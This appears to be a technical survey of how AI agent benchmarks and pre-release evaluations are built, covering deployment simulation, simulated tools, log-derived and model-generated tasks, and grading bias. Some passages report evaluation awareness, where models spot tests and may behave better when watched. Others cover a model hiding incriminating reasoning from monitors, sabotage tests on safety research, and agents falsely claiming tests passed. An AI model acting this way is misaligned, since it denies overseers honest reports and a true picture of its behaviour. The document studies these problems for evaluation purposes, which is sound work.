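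The forecasts in the table also aren't strictly forecasts, because they were registered after GPT-5.4's release. OpenAI registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, but those didn't significantly beat either the old rates or the Challenging Prompts. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new numbers in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. In the final analysis, the simulation narrowly beat the Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected errors in the data after seeing the results and says this shouldn't count as confirmation.

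### Where the errors came from

A simulation can go wrong because its environment differs from the real product, or because its prefixes differ from the conversations that the new model will actually have. Williams and colleagues separated these by also simulating GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}$$

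The first ratio on the right compares GPT-5.4 in the simulator with GPT-5.4 in real use, so it captures errors from the environment. The second holds the model and the simulator fixed and changes only the prefixes. Suppose the real rate is 100 and the simulator gives 50 on GPT-5.4's own prefixes and 80 on the older ones. The environment halves the rate and the older prefixes raise it 1.6-fold, so the forecast of 80 is only 20% too low because two larger errors partly cancel.

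For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. This is encouraging because a company can fix its simulator but can't know what users will ask next month. The team suspects the main cause was a setup for generating responses that differed from the live product's, and has since changed it.

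The fix seems to have helped. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a later simulation of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations had a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content. However, the changes also meant that OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.5 could no longer be fairly compared with the new measurements. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI instead compared two simulations on the same kind of traffic, so that flaws common to both would tend to cancel. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses.

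Old prefixes can still be misleading. In the typical category, misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the product's instructions during those weeks complicate the comparison. It is therefore better to use the most recent conversations available.

The method is also limited in its ability to measure rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the lowest measurable rate as about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs independently with probability $q$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ responses is $1-(1-q)^N$. For a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million gives a chance of just under 10%. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests to look for such failures deliberately.

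### Simulating the tools

A chatbot's next turn is usually text, but an agent may make many tool calls before it replies, and each call needs a result. The prefix has results only for the calls the old model made. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, such as deleting someone's files.

OpenAI's answer is to have another language model play the tools. Left to itself, the simulator has to guess what a file contains or what a command would print. Williams and colleagues gave it four aids:

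- **The original run.** If the new model makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the recorded result. It can also reproduce a network failure that happened at the time.
- **The codebase from that moment**, in an isolated container. The simulator can run many commands there and report what really happened.
- **A database of past calls and results** from other conversations, which shows what a given tool's output normally looks like.
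- **Read-only access to network services**, so that it can look up what a request would probably have returned.

The team tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. In the realism test, GPT-5.4 had produced the original turns, and GPT-5.5 produced new ones with simulated tools. A judge built on GPT-5.4 saw the shared prefix and both continuations and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

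This finding shows that the simulated runs look real to one model, but a plausible simulated result can still be false. In the refund task, suppose the old agent opened order 17 and the new one opens order 18. The original run has no result for order 18, and the database may contain nothing similar. The simulator could invent a delivery date, and the new agent might then refuse a refund that the shop owes. A reader who doesn't know the shop would see nothing odd in the transcript. The first of the aids also becomes less useful as the new model departs further from the old one's path.

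Comparing rates of misbehaviour is a better check. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, the rates were close to those in real use, just about within the margins of error. Invented details may therefore matter little for estimating how often an agent misbehaves, but they matter much more for a benchmark that checks whether the agent paid the right refund.

OpenAI now uses the method on agents before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. Some of OpenAI's judges rely on that reasoning, so part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour they now miss.

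### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the company that runs a model has its recent logs. To see what outsiders could do, Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection recorded with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. With WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

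That is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but it doesn't carry over well to agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) singled out six kinds of misbehaviour closely tied to agent work, such as lying about tools, and found that errors on these were about 37 times as large as on the rest. WildChat has little that resembles a modern agent session. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only says hello.

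Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from four companies, with an OpenAI model as the judge. They compared the ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool in which one language model invents a high-stakes scenario and plays the user and the tools for the model being tested. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs, even though WildChat's conversations are real and mostly mundane.

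One explanation is that models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well under pressure. Another is that Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as making things up, which WildChat measures too. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. Under either explanation, a synthetic test can rank models much as a test built from real conversations would, even if its scenarios don't resemble real use.

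### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, or its reasoning that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2's responses in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify whole transcripts as tests or real use, searched the original's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested, and looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

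| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |

Simulated conversations were close to real ones on all three measures. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, according to OpenAI's announcement. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

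The traditional tests included SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real GitHub issues, so real source material evidently isn't enough to make a test look real. The classifier relied largely on the format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to put the answer in `solution.py`. A prefix from a log avoids these cues because nobody wrote it as a test.

The classifier's result measures what a model can detect when asked, which is different from what it thinks about while working. The team found no statements about alignment testing in the reasoning on capability tests such as SWE-bench, so a benchmark of coding skill may lose little by being recognisable. Being recognisable is a more serious problem for a benchmark of honesty or caution, because the model might be honest only when it suspects a test.

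Tool errors and files that change unexpectedly can arouse suspicion in real sessions as well as simulated ones, according to a reply in the discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a forum post about the paper. The reply suggests that a simulation without realistic tools can produce too little suspicion because fewer things go wrong in it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, tried to separate the different cues. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) started with logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model summarised each session's task, and a modified version of Petri acted out the task from the beginning instead of continuing the recorded conversation. The team had studied Claude Code's network traffic to copy its tools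 and the way it manages context.

Models then saw a real transcript and a simulated one and had to say which was the test. On these everyday tasks, most did slightly worse than chance, and the best reached only 62%. A simulated environment can therefore look real if its tasks and tools closely follow real ones, which helps teams that can't replay their logs. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulated transcripts it had produced itself.

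The same environment was much less convincing when the task was unusual. To test whether models would sabotage safety research, the institute had them work on projects such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself. Models could reliably distinguish these sessions from the staff's real ones, often because the test sessions had higher stakes. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7%.

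Souly and colleagues distinguish environment-driven suspicion, which comes from fake-looking tools or users, from task-driven suspicion, which comes from the request itself. Better simulation can reduce environment-driven suspicion. Task-driven suspicion is harder to remove because a log of ordinary work contains few dangerous requests to copy, but it may not always need removing. If an agent would be just as suspicious of the same request in real use, the test still represents real use.

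### Cutting a trace just before a mistake

Most moments in a random sample are uneventful, so studying a rare fault this way takes a very large number of conversations. ByteDance's *TraceDance* (September 2026) instead selects the moments when a deployed agent made a particular mistake. It assumes that a situation in which one model went wrong will probably cause trouble for others.

ByteDance collected 252,557 sessions from people using Claude Code and OpenClaw. The researchers set aside 20,000 to find out which mistakes were common, leaving 232,557 for the system to search. Because having a language model read them all would cost too much, a program first scans the sessions for visible signs of a given mistake, such as a failed call followed by an identical one, and a small, cheap model reads only the matches to confirm them. A successful request for a benchmark took an average of 128,297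 session scans, which left 706 candidates for the model and produced about 40 test items. In a comparison on three kinds of mistake, with a budget of 10 million tokens for each, this method found an average of 57 suitable sessions, compared with 37 for a keyword search and 17 for direct reading by the model.

The program can find only mistakes that leave the signs it looks for. When the small model read some sessions directly, it confirmed 67 cases in which an agent gave false reassurance about an unsolved problem, of which the program had found only 42. The program looked for reassurance shortly after a tool error, so it missed problems that the user had reported in words. A benchmark built this way contains real situations but overrepresents the ones that are easy to describe in code.

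Where to cut depends on the mistake.

| What the item tests | What the model sees last | Example of the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| An action | The situation before the action | Deleting something without asking |
| A response to failure | The failed call and its error | Repeating the call unchanged |
| A claim about the work | The work and its results | Reporting that tests passed when none did |

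The system also removes the old model's private reasoning, which could mislead the new one. Three LLM judges then score the new model's turn from 0 to 5 on a rubric for that mistake, and the turn passes if its average score is at least 4. The system does not execute the tool calls in that turn.

This process produced 4,125 items in 107 benchmarks. Two human annotators independently checked a sample of 100 items, and both confirmed that the old agent had made the stated mistake in 84. They disagreed about 11 others and both rejected 4, so many of the doubtful items are borderline.

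Nine leading models passed an average of 26.7% of the items, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest pass rate at 33.5%. To pass, a response had to avoid the mistake and also be good. Of the failed responses, 38.1% repeated the mistake, while 57.0% avoided it but fell short in some other way. About 28% of all responses therefore repeated the mistake.

The absolute numbers also depend on the pass mark. With the normal pass mark, models passed 8.1% of items that required a check before proceeding, such as reading the log of a failed job before running it again. With a pass mark of 3, they passed 26.8%. But whichever pass mark or judge the researchers used, models did best at writing valid tool calls (67.9% with the normal pass mark) and worst at making the necessary checks. An overall ranking can hide differences between behaviours. Kimi-K3 finished more than 10 points behind Opus 4.8 overall,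 but when an error message explained how to fix the problem, Kimi-K3 followed the advice 57.8% of the time and Opus 27.8%.

### Choosing items by one model's failures

Suppose agents A and B each fail on 100 of the same 1,000 decisions, with 40 failures in common. If A is the deployed agent and a builder makes a benchmark from its 100 failures, B will fail 40 items, while A will fail all 100 if it behaves as before. B therefore appears far better, although the two agents are equally good. A benchmark built the same way from B's logs would make A appear far better.

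In practice, A would pass some of the items on a second attempt, because a model's responses vary between attempts. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the benchmark still omits the 60 decisions that only B fails. A handled those well, so nothing in the logs marks them as difficult.

OpenAI describes a similar effect in its GPT-6 Astra document. Astra refused more of a set of harmful requests than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did, which OpenAI says is expected because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. The Challenging Prompts tests have the same problem. They consist of prompts on which older models did badly, so a new model can score better just by failing on different prompts.

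*TraceDance* checks for this bias. Most of its items come from sessions run by ByteDance's own Doubao Seed models, and a newer model in that family, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, was among the nine tested. For each item, the researchers compared Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's result with the average of the other eight models. Its pass rate relative to that average was 0.9 percentage points lower on items from Doubao sessions than on items from other models' sessions, and three other models had similar gaps. The data rule out a disadvantage of more than about 3 points.

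This is reassuring about the newer model, but the check only compares a successor with its rivals. The models that made the original mistakes weren't tested. The check also can't detect missing items, such as situations that Doubao handles well and Claude doesn't. This problem is most serious for a team deciding whether to replace its current agent, because that agent supplied all the failures. The team should at least rerun the current agent on the same items and add a random sample of moments from the logs when nothing went wrong.

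### One turn from a long chain

An item in *TraceDance* shows a problem with stopping a test after one turn. An agent has to check three share prices but can't install the software it needs. The error message lists several solutions, including installing it in a separate "virtual environment". Kimi-K3 created one and passed with an average score of 4.33. Claude Opus 4.8 first checked whether the software was already installed, scored 2 and failed. Opus may well have created the virtual environment on its next turn, a few seconds later, but the test had already ended.

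The same rule penalises planning. Responses that began by writing a to-do list passed 4.6% of the time, compared with 30.8% for other responses to the same items. Nine in ten of the to-do list responses contained no other tool call, so the judges saw a plan and no action. Some of these plans may have led nowhere, but the judges can't tell which from a single turn. They can also pass a response that looks right but fails when someone runs it.

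A long prefix can make such a test look deeper than it is. If the prefix contains 40 calls that each depend on the one before, the old model completed that chain and the new model adds only one call. In the refund task, cutting the log after the agent lists the orders tests whether the new model fetches the policy before it pays. This checks one important dependency, but not whether the model can complete the whole refund.

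A builder also cannot calculate the success rate for a whole chain from results on single turns. If a model had a 0.95 probability of getting each step right and could not repair errors, it would complete a 20-step chain with a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. But real agents fix some of their errors, while other errors make the next step harder. Pass rates from *TraceDance* are even less suitable for this calculation because its items come from moments where a model had already failed.

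OpenAI's tool simulator can follow an agent further, since one response may include many dependent calls. But each invented result becomes input to the next call, and the recorded run becomes less useful as the agent departs from it. In early experiments, OpenAI found no meaningful gain in accuracy from simulating several turns of conversation. Those experiments were about how often models misbehave, so they don't show that one turn is enough to judge whether an agent can finish a long job.

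Cutting the same trace in several places would test more of the steps, but each test would still start from the old model's history. If the new model would have looked up the wrong customer at the start of the refund, a test that begins after the lookup won't expose the mistake, because the history already contains the right customer.

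## Writing new and harder tasks with language models

Logs contain only tasks that people have already brought to an agent. If no refund in the logs took nine tool calls, the logs can't supply a nine-call refund task. A language model can write one, but the request, environment and label have to agree with one another. A model that writes all three without constraints can easily produce a request about an order that isn't in the database, or a label that doesn't follow from the request.

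Builders reduce this risk by starting from one fixed part of the task and generating the rest to match it. The fixed part can be the sequence of calls, a finished database, a solution that an agent has already carried out, or a full history of how the data was produced.

### Starting from the calls

People usually write the request first and then work out which calls it needs. *A Matter of TASTE* argues that this covers only a narrow range of tool use. The 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, use only 30 different sequences of tools. The paper's method, TASTE, reverses the order:

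1. A small statistical model proposes sequences of tools, choosing each tool on the basis of the two before it.
2. A language model judges whether a realistic request could lead to each sequence, and the statistical model updates its counts. This loop runs for 3,000 attempts.
3. The system samples 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones together, and takes the most central sequence from each group.
4. A language model writes a scenario for each sequence, with step-by-step instructions for a simulated customer and the database records the task needs.
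5. Programs check that the records exist and the calls run. An agent then tries to complete the task using hints, which are the correct calls in shuffled order with some arguments hidden.
6. A language model makes the task harder by making the customer vague or uncooperative and adding decoy records, such as a fully booked flight on the right route. The required calls stay the same, and the agent in step 5 tries the task again.

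With the settings used in the experiments, the chance of choosing tool $t$ after the two previous tools $c$ is

$$P(t \mid c) \propto \left(\frac{S^+(t \mid c)}{S^-(t \mid c)}\right)^{T}$$

Here $S^+$ and $S^-$ are the smoothed frequencies of $t$ after $c$ in sequences that the language model judged plausible and implausible, and $T$ falls from 3 towards 1 during training. Suppose changing a reservation follows cancelling it in 1% of the plausible cases and 20% of the implausible ones. The ratio is then 0.05, and the system will rarely propose that step. A language model judged 6.7% of sequences acceptable when tools were picked at random and 86.7% after training, but its judgments don't show that customers would make such requests.

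The paper defines coverage as how well the tasks span structurally different sequences of tools, ignoring differences in wording. One measure is the average edit distance between sequences, which is how much one must be changed, by inserting, deleting or replacing calls, to match another. Difficulty means how well the tasks separate stronger agents from weaker ones, so a benchmark doesn't help if every agent fails it or every agent passes it. Tasks can be difficult because of their structure, such as a long sequence with many calls that change data, or because of the interaction, such as a misleading customer.

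TASTE produced 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks for $725. The table compares success rates on a corrected version of τ²-bench and on the new tasks. Gemini-3-Flash simulated the customer.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% → 64% | 67% → 54% | 81% → 72% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72% → 34% | 88% → 44% | 90% → 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57% → 49% | 92% → 59% | 55% → 44% |
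| DeepSeek-3.1 | 49% → 41% | 47% → 47% | 53% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 58% → 21% | 79% → 36% | 35% → 27% |
| Qwen-32B | 50% → 13% | 48% → 27% | 40% → 38% |

The choice of simulated customer also affects an agent's ranking. Gemini-3-Flash fell from joint first to fourth on the airline tasks in this table, but with GPT-5.2 as the customer it scored 56% and stayed first among five agents. In the paper's headline, Gemini-3-Flash dropped to between 0.28 and 0.61, but the 0.28 comes from a stricter measure that requires success in all three runs, so it isn't comparable with the single-run scores.

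### A refund in nine calls

The earlier refund task has five calls and a dependency depth of four. Suppose the sampler proposes a longer sequence for a customer who bought two kettles in separate orders.

| Call | What it does | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Looks up the customer | Nothing |
| B | Lists the customer's orders | A |
| F1, F2 | Fetch the delivery record for each order | B |
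| C | Fetches the refund policy | Nothing |
| D | Refunds one order as store credit | F1, F2 and C |
| G | Searches for a blue kettle | Nothing |
| H | Orders it with the credit | D and G |
| E | Emails the customer | H |

This sequence has nine calls. Its longest chain is A, B, F1, D, H, E, so its depth is six. The second delivery lookup adds a call but no depth, because the agent can make both lookups at the same time.

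A language model's first draft of the request might follow the table: "Look up my account, list my orders, check both deliveries, read the refund policy..." An agent could complete that task by following instructions. A better request gives only the goal: "One of my kettles came after the date you promised. I'd like a blue one instead, paid for with store credit. Email me when it's done." The agent has to work out that it needs the delivery records, and that it can't place the new order until it has issued the credit.

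This request must have exactly one right answer given what is in the database. Only one kettle can have arrived late, the policy must allow a refund for lateness, and the credit must cover the new price. The shop must also sell only one blue kettle. If it sold two, either would satisfy the customer, but only one would match the label.

The generator could then make the task harder by adding a discontinued blue kettle to the catalogue, or by having the customer insist on the wrong order number. Either change gives the agent more chances to make a mistake without making the reference sequence deeper.

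### Giving the generator more access than the solver

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) starts from a complete database. The team, from Tencent and two universities, built simulated versions of QQ Music, Tencent Meeting and the game Honor of Kings. A language model filled the tables in order of dependency, artists before albums and albums before songs, and the database rejected any record that pointed to a missing one. The three databases contain 76,317 rows.

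Claude Opus 4.7 then created tasks on temporary copies, where it could query all the data and run code. It inspected the data, chose what to change, made the change and summarised what the user wanted. The system recorded the resulting database changes as the label. A rewriting step then replaced any values the model had looked up with the rule that produced them. For example, the request might mention "the unavailable songs in my favorites" without listing or counting them.

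The agent under test has only the product's ordinary tools, such as those for searching for songs or booking a room. It may have to page through hundreds of records to find what the generator found with one query. A task requires 24.9 row changes on average, and one wrong row fails the run.

The best model, Kimi-K3, passed 73.79% of its runs on the 323 tasks. It passed all three runs on 58.82% of tasks and at least one run on 87.62%. If every run had an independent 73.79% chance of success, it would pass all three on only about 40% of tasks. Its failures are therefore concentrated on particular tasks, but its results were still inconsistent on the 28.80% of tasks where it passed only one or two runs.

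### Finding a solution before writing the question

*Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes TRACE, a system in which an agent explores from an existing task to create a harder one. Most of the starting tasks come from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, files and code. A proposer suggests changes to the task. An executor tries them with real tools, records every action and result, and then writes a question that the recorded solution answers. A validator repeats each step to check that the results match the record, and also reviews the logic of the whole solution.

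One original question asks for the volume of a fish bag given in a University of Leicester paper about feeding a dragon. The new version asks how many kilograms of fish a character can carry in identical cylindrical containers made from 5 square metres of sheet metal, with a limit of 80 kilograms per filled container. This changes a simple lookup into an optimisation problem that requires calculus as well as values from the paper.

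After two rounds, GPT-5-Mini's score fell from 45.5% to 17.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 41.8% to 18.8%. Some scores rose on tasks derived from GAIA's hardest level, where GPT-5-Mini went from 19.2% to 37.5%. Judging from the published percentages, this group had only eight tasks in the second round, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

### Keeping a history of the data

Answering questions about company data often requires knowing how the data reached its current state. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulates that history. In the paper's example, a coffee shop starts recording each customer's choice of milk on day 3, so earlier sales have no entry for it. On day 10, a memo introduces free drinks for staff. An analyst counting paid oat-milk drinks has to know about both events.

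A language model proposes the events, and a user can review them. The system turns each event into a program built from 12 fixed operations and schedules it on a virtual calendar. Running the calendar produces the databases, the documents and a log of every operation. The agents under test never have access to the log.

Language models then write questions and the database queries that should answer them. The system checks these queries against the log and runs them on the finished database to get the reference answers. One question was how many customers had Bronze loyalty status on August 21. The first query used the current table and returned 880, but according to the log, the company had reassigned customers on August 26. A corrected query used the historical records and returned 826.

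The Google team generated seven simulated companies and 256 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 88.8% correctly when it could search the files, and 54.6% when it had only the structure of the database. The files therefore contain much of what an agent needs. However, these tasks test analysis and don't require the agent to change anything.

### Requests that give away the plan

A request written directly from a list of calls tends to repeat the list. *From Failure to Mastery* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in generating training data by describing the whole sequence as one imaginary higher-level tool, then writing a request that needs that tool. In the kettle example, the nine calls would become "replace a late item", and the language model would write its request from that description. A small model trained on this data improved from 62.1% to 79.1% on BFCL, which shows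 that the data is useful for training but doesn't measure how well the requests hide their steps.

TASTE's unhardened tasks have the same problem, because the simulated customer's instructions give the steps in order. This may make the tasks much easier. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate apps, DeepSeek-3.1 solved 41.7% of 24 original tasks but 84% of 50 unhardened tasks generated by TASTE, though the two sets could also differ in other ways. All four models tested scored between 84% and 86% on the generated tasks, so those tasks hardly separated them.

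In its last step, TASTE rewrites the customer's instructions to hide the plan. Success rates on airline and retail tasks were 36% to 55% lower after Gemini-3 hardened the tasks this way. However, the same step also adds decoys and false claims. In one airline example, the customer names a credit card that isn't on file, claims a higher membership level and asks for three times the correct compensation. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop came from hiding the plan, and a benchmark full of such customers may be a poor measure of how well agents serve mostly honest ones.

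Zhang and colleagues use a narrower check that rejects almost any question that names a table used in its answer. A program can apply this rule without error, but the rule doesn't reject a question that describes the right table without naming it.

### Impossible and ambiguous tasks

TASTE uses the agent with hints to filter out impossible tasks. The researchers tested this check on 136 human-written tasks, 17 of which were faulty. The published figures imply that the check rejected all eight faulty airline tasks and seven of the nine faulty retail tasks, along with about a fifth of the sound ones. Of the retail tasks it accepted, 97% were sound.

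That 97% is high partly because nearly 90% of the retail tasks were sound to begin with. If half of a new batch were faulty and the retail error rates stayed the same, about a fifth of the accepted tasks would be faulty. *A Matter of TASTE* reports a manual check of the 15 finished tasks that no agent had solved, which found all of them valid. This is good evidence that the hardest tasks aren't broken, but it doesn't rule out wrong labels among the other 263.

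Zheng and colleagues gave each E-Bench task to three strong models and kept it only if at least two reproduced the recorded change. These models had the same database access as the generator, so their agreement doesn't prove that the tasks can be solved with the ordinary tools. Kimi-K3 later solved 87.62% of the tasks at least once with those tools, which suggests that they are sufficient for most tasks. But two validating models can also misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

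Repeating a recorded solution has a similar weakness. It can confirm that a calculation gives the same number, but not that the question has only one reasonable interpretation. In the fish problem, for instance, it's unclear whether the 80-kilogram limit includes the metal container. Guo and colleagues ask a language model to check for a unique answer, but acknowledge that people didn't comprehensively review the tasks.

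SynthCorp has a more direct test for ambiguity in questions that combine several conditions. One language model turns the formal specification into a question, and another tries to recover the specification from the question alone. Even so, an audit found that 56% of Opus 5.5's failed runs with file access had the right numbers but formatted the answer differently from the label, for example by giving names instead of ID codes. Three tasks looked hardest because every model failed them, but 53 of the 54 failed runs had computed the correct answer and were marked wrong because of a fault in the grading.

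### More calls without more difficulty

In one of TASTE's retail tasks, repeated lookups make the reference sequence of tool calls longer but not harder. The customer asks for the list of product categories three times, the last time claiming to have closed it by accident. The hardened version of the task mentions the list only once, but the reference sequence still includes the repeated lookups. Since the grader checks only the final state of the database, an agent can skip them and pass. Retail reference sequences average 10.66 calls, while the shortest successful runs average 9.19.

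Length is still somewhat related to difficulty. Agents did 13 to 20 percentage points worse on TASTE's long tasks than on its short ones. On airline and retail tasks, they did 16 to 31 points worse when a task had many data-changing calls than when it had few. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of dependency depth, which ToolSpace and MCP-Bench address more directly.

A second version of E-Bench provides another way to separate tedious work from difficult decisions. In this version, agents can write code that calls the product's tools, so a short loop can replace dozens of separate calls. The average number of calls the models issued directly fell from 60.4 to 15.9 per task, but the average success rate rose only from 54.6% to 63.9%. Most failures therefore seem to be caused by something other than the effort of issuing many calls. The two averages may not cover the same set of tasks,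 since most of the published percentages for the code version match whole numbers of tasks out of 284, not 323.

For questions that combine several conditions, SynthCorp removes one condition at a time and checks that the answer changes, which catches conditions that only add words. A builder could check the kettle task in a similar way by asking whether any later step depends on each lookup. Without such a check, a "harder" version may be no harder than the original, and many of those in AgentJudgeBench turned out to be only paraphrases.

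TRACE tests new questions on a separate agent that hasn't seen the recorded solution, and discards as too easy any question the agent reliably answers. This removed 42 questions in each round. The check is sensible, but some of the drop in later scores comes from the filtering itself, because other models tend to find the same questions easy. The check also increases the share of broken tasks, since the agent can't reliably match a wrong recorded answer. If 10 of 115 questions had wrong answers and the check removed 42 sound ones, the faulty share would rise from 9% to 14%.

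Kimi-K2 wrote thousands more tokens per task after each round of TRACE, but that doesn't show the tasks were still solvable, since a model may also write more when a question is impossible. The evolved tasks also separated the four tested models less well, which makes them worse by TASTE's definition of difficulty. The models' scores ranged from 25.5% to 45.5% on the original tasks and from 13.0% to 18.8% after two rounds.

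### Repeated patterns

TASTE's grouping step is meant to prevent a benchmark from testing the same procedure many times under different names. It treats two similar searches as closer than a search and a cancellation, and takes one sequence from each group. The 50 resulting airline tasks all have different sequences.

The reported gain in variety is partly due to longer sequences. The average edit distance between airline sequences rose from 3.76 to 8.42, but the sequences also became four times as long, so they had more room to differ. A more informative comparison used sequences of equal length. The researchers asked GPT-6 Luna to write 100 airline sequences directly and sampled another 100 from TASTE's statistical model. Luna's set contained 56 different sequences and TASTE's contained 68. TASTE's set also repeated short runs of tools less often, although its average edit distance was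 only slightly higher (3.51 compared with 3.34). The researchers didn't check how many of these sequences were plausible.

SynthCorp's queries are varied too, and 91.8% have a unique structure. But a varied set of generated tasks can still underrepresent a whole kind of work. Questions involving images and other media fell from 17.1% of the original GAIA set to 4.8% after TRACE's first round. A builder who wants to keep the original mix has to set a quota for each category or seed the generator with tasks from logs.

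### Whether generated tasks favour their author

A model may do better on tasks it wrote because they suit its strengths, use familiar wording or contain its own mistakes. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this with seven language models that each wrote mathematics and language-understanding questions. The paper divided each model's score by the average score of all seven, then compared this ratio on the model's own questions with the ratio on a human-written benchmark.

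The ratio was higher on a model's own questions by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the average model scores 50%, an advantage of 0.103 equals about five percentage points. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. A model that makes an error while writing the answer key is likely to repeat it while taking the test and receive credit for it. Topic choice and writing style mattered much less.

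Using the same model as author and judge makes the problem worse. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for translation and then rank the three models' translations. They define the bias of model $i$ as

$$\text{bias}_i = \theta_{i,i} - \frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o \neq i}\theta_{i,o}$$

where $M$ is the set of models and $\theta_{i,o}$ is the average rank of model $i$ on a benchmark built by model $o$. First place is 1, so a negative bias means that a model ranks itself better than the others rank it.

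In translation from four less common languages into English, the average bias was between −0.09 and −0.24 when an independent program scored the translations. It grew to between −0.26 and −0.55 when the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations. In that case, each model ranked itself first. Choosing the most varied texts reduced the bias that came from writing them. In a test with English chat prompts, the combined bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude but −0.205 for GPT-4.1.

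Neither study used agent tasks, so the effect could be much larger or smaller on them. TASTE's results show no obvious advantage for the model family that wrote the tasks. Gemini models wrote and checked its tasks and made them harder, but Gemini-3-Flash's scores fell more than Claude Sonnet 4.6's in all three domains. This comparison can't rule out an advantage, because a model that had seen the older public tasks during training would also score lower on new ones. Yuan and colleagues found evidence of such leaks in some of the models they studied.

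Hardening can put the models it targets at a disadvantage. The AppWorld experiment hardened its tasks against Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude had the highest score on the original tasks and led or tied for first on the unhardened ones, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash came first on the hardened tasks with 60%, compared with 56% for Claude and 50% for Gemini. With only 50 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but hardening against particular models carries the same risk of bias as choosing items from one model's failures.

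Computing labels by running calls or queries removes many of the errors that Yuan and colleagues identified, but not errors in understanding the question. In SynthCorp's Bronze example, Opus 5.5 gave the same wrong answer, 880, in all 12 runs. Without the correction from the log, the benchmark would have marked all of them correct.

A builder can measure the bias by having two models, A and B, each write a set of tasks, then testing both models on each set. Suppose A beats B by 5 points on A's tasks and loses by 6 points on B's. If the sets are otherwise comparable, the 11-point swing is due to authorship, and neither set alone can show which model is better.

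Combining several generators should reduce the effect. In *Silencer*, the models rewrote one another's questions, helped correct the labels and contributed to a weighted mixture. The average correlation between scores on the generated and human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. But a mixture can't correct a mistake that all its generators make, so it still needs evidence from outside the models, such as an execution log or an expert's judgement.

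## Counting and controlling dependency depth

A language model can write a task with as many tool calls as a builder asks for, but two tasks with the same number of calls can differ in dependency depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent calls, and in branching, how much the chains split and merge. A call is a fork if several later calls need its result, and a join if it needs the results of several earlier ones. The refund task has one join, call D, which needs both the customer's orders and the refund policy.

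These dependencies limit the orders a correct agent can use. An order is legal if every call comes after the calls it depends on.

| Task | Calls | Depth | Legal orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Kettle replacement | 9 | 6 | 70 |
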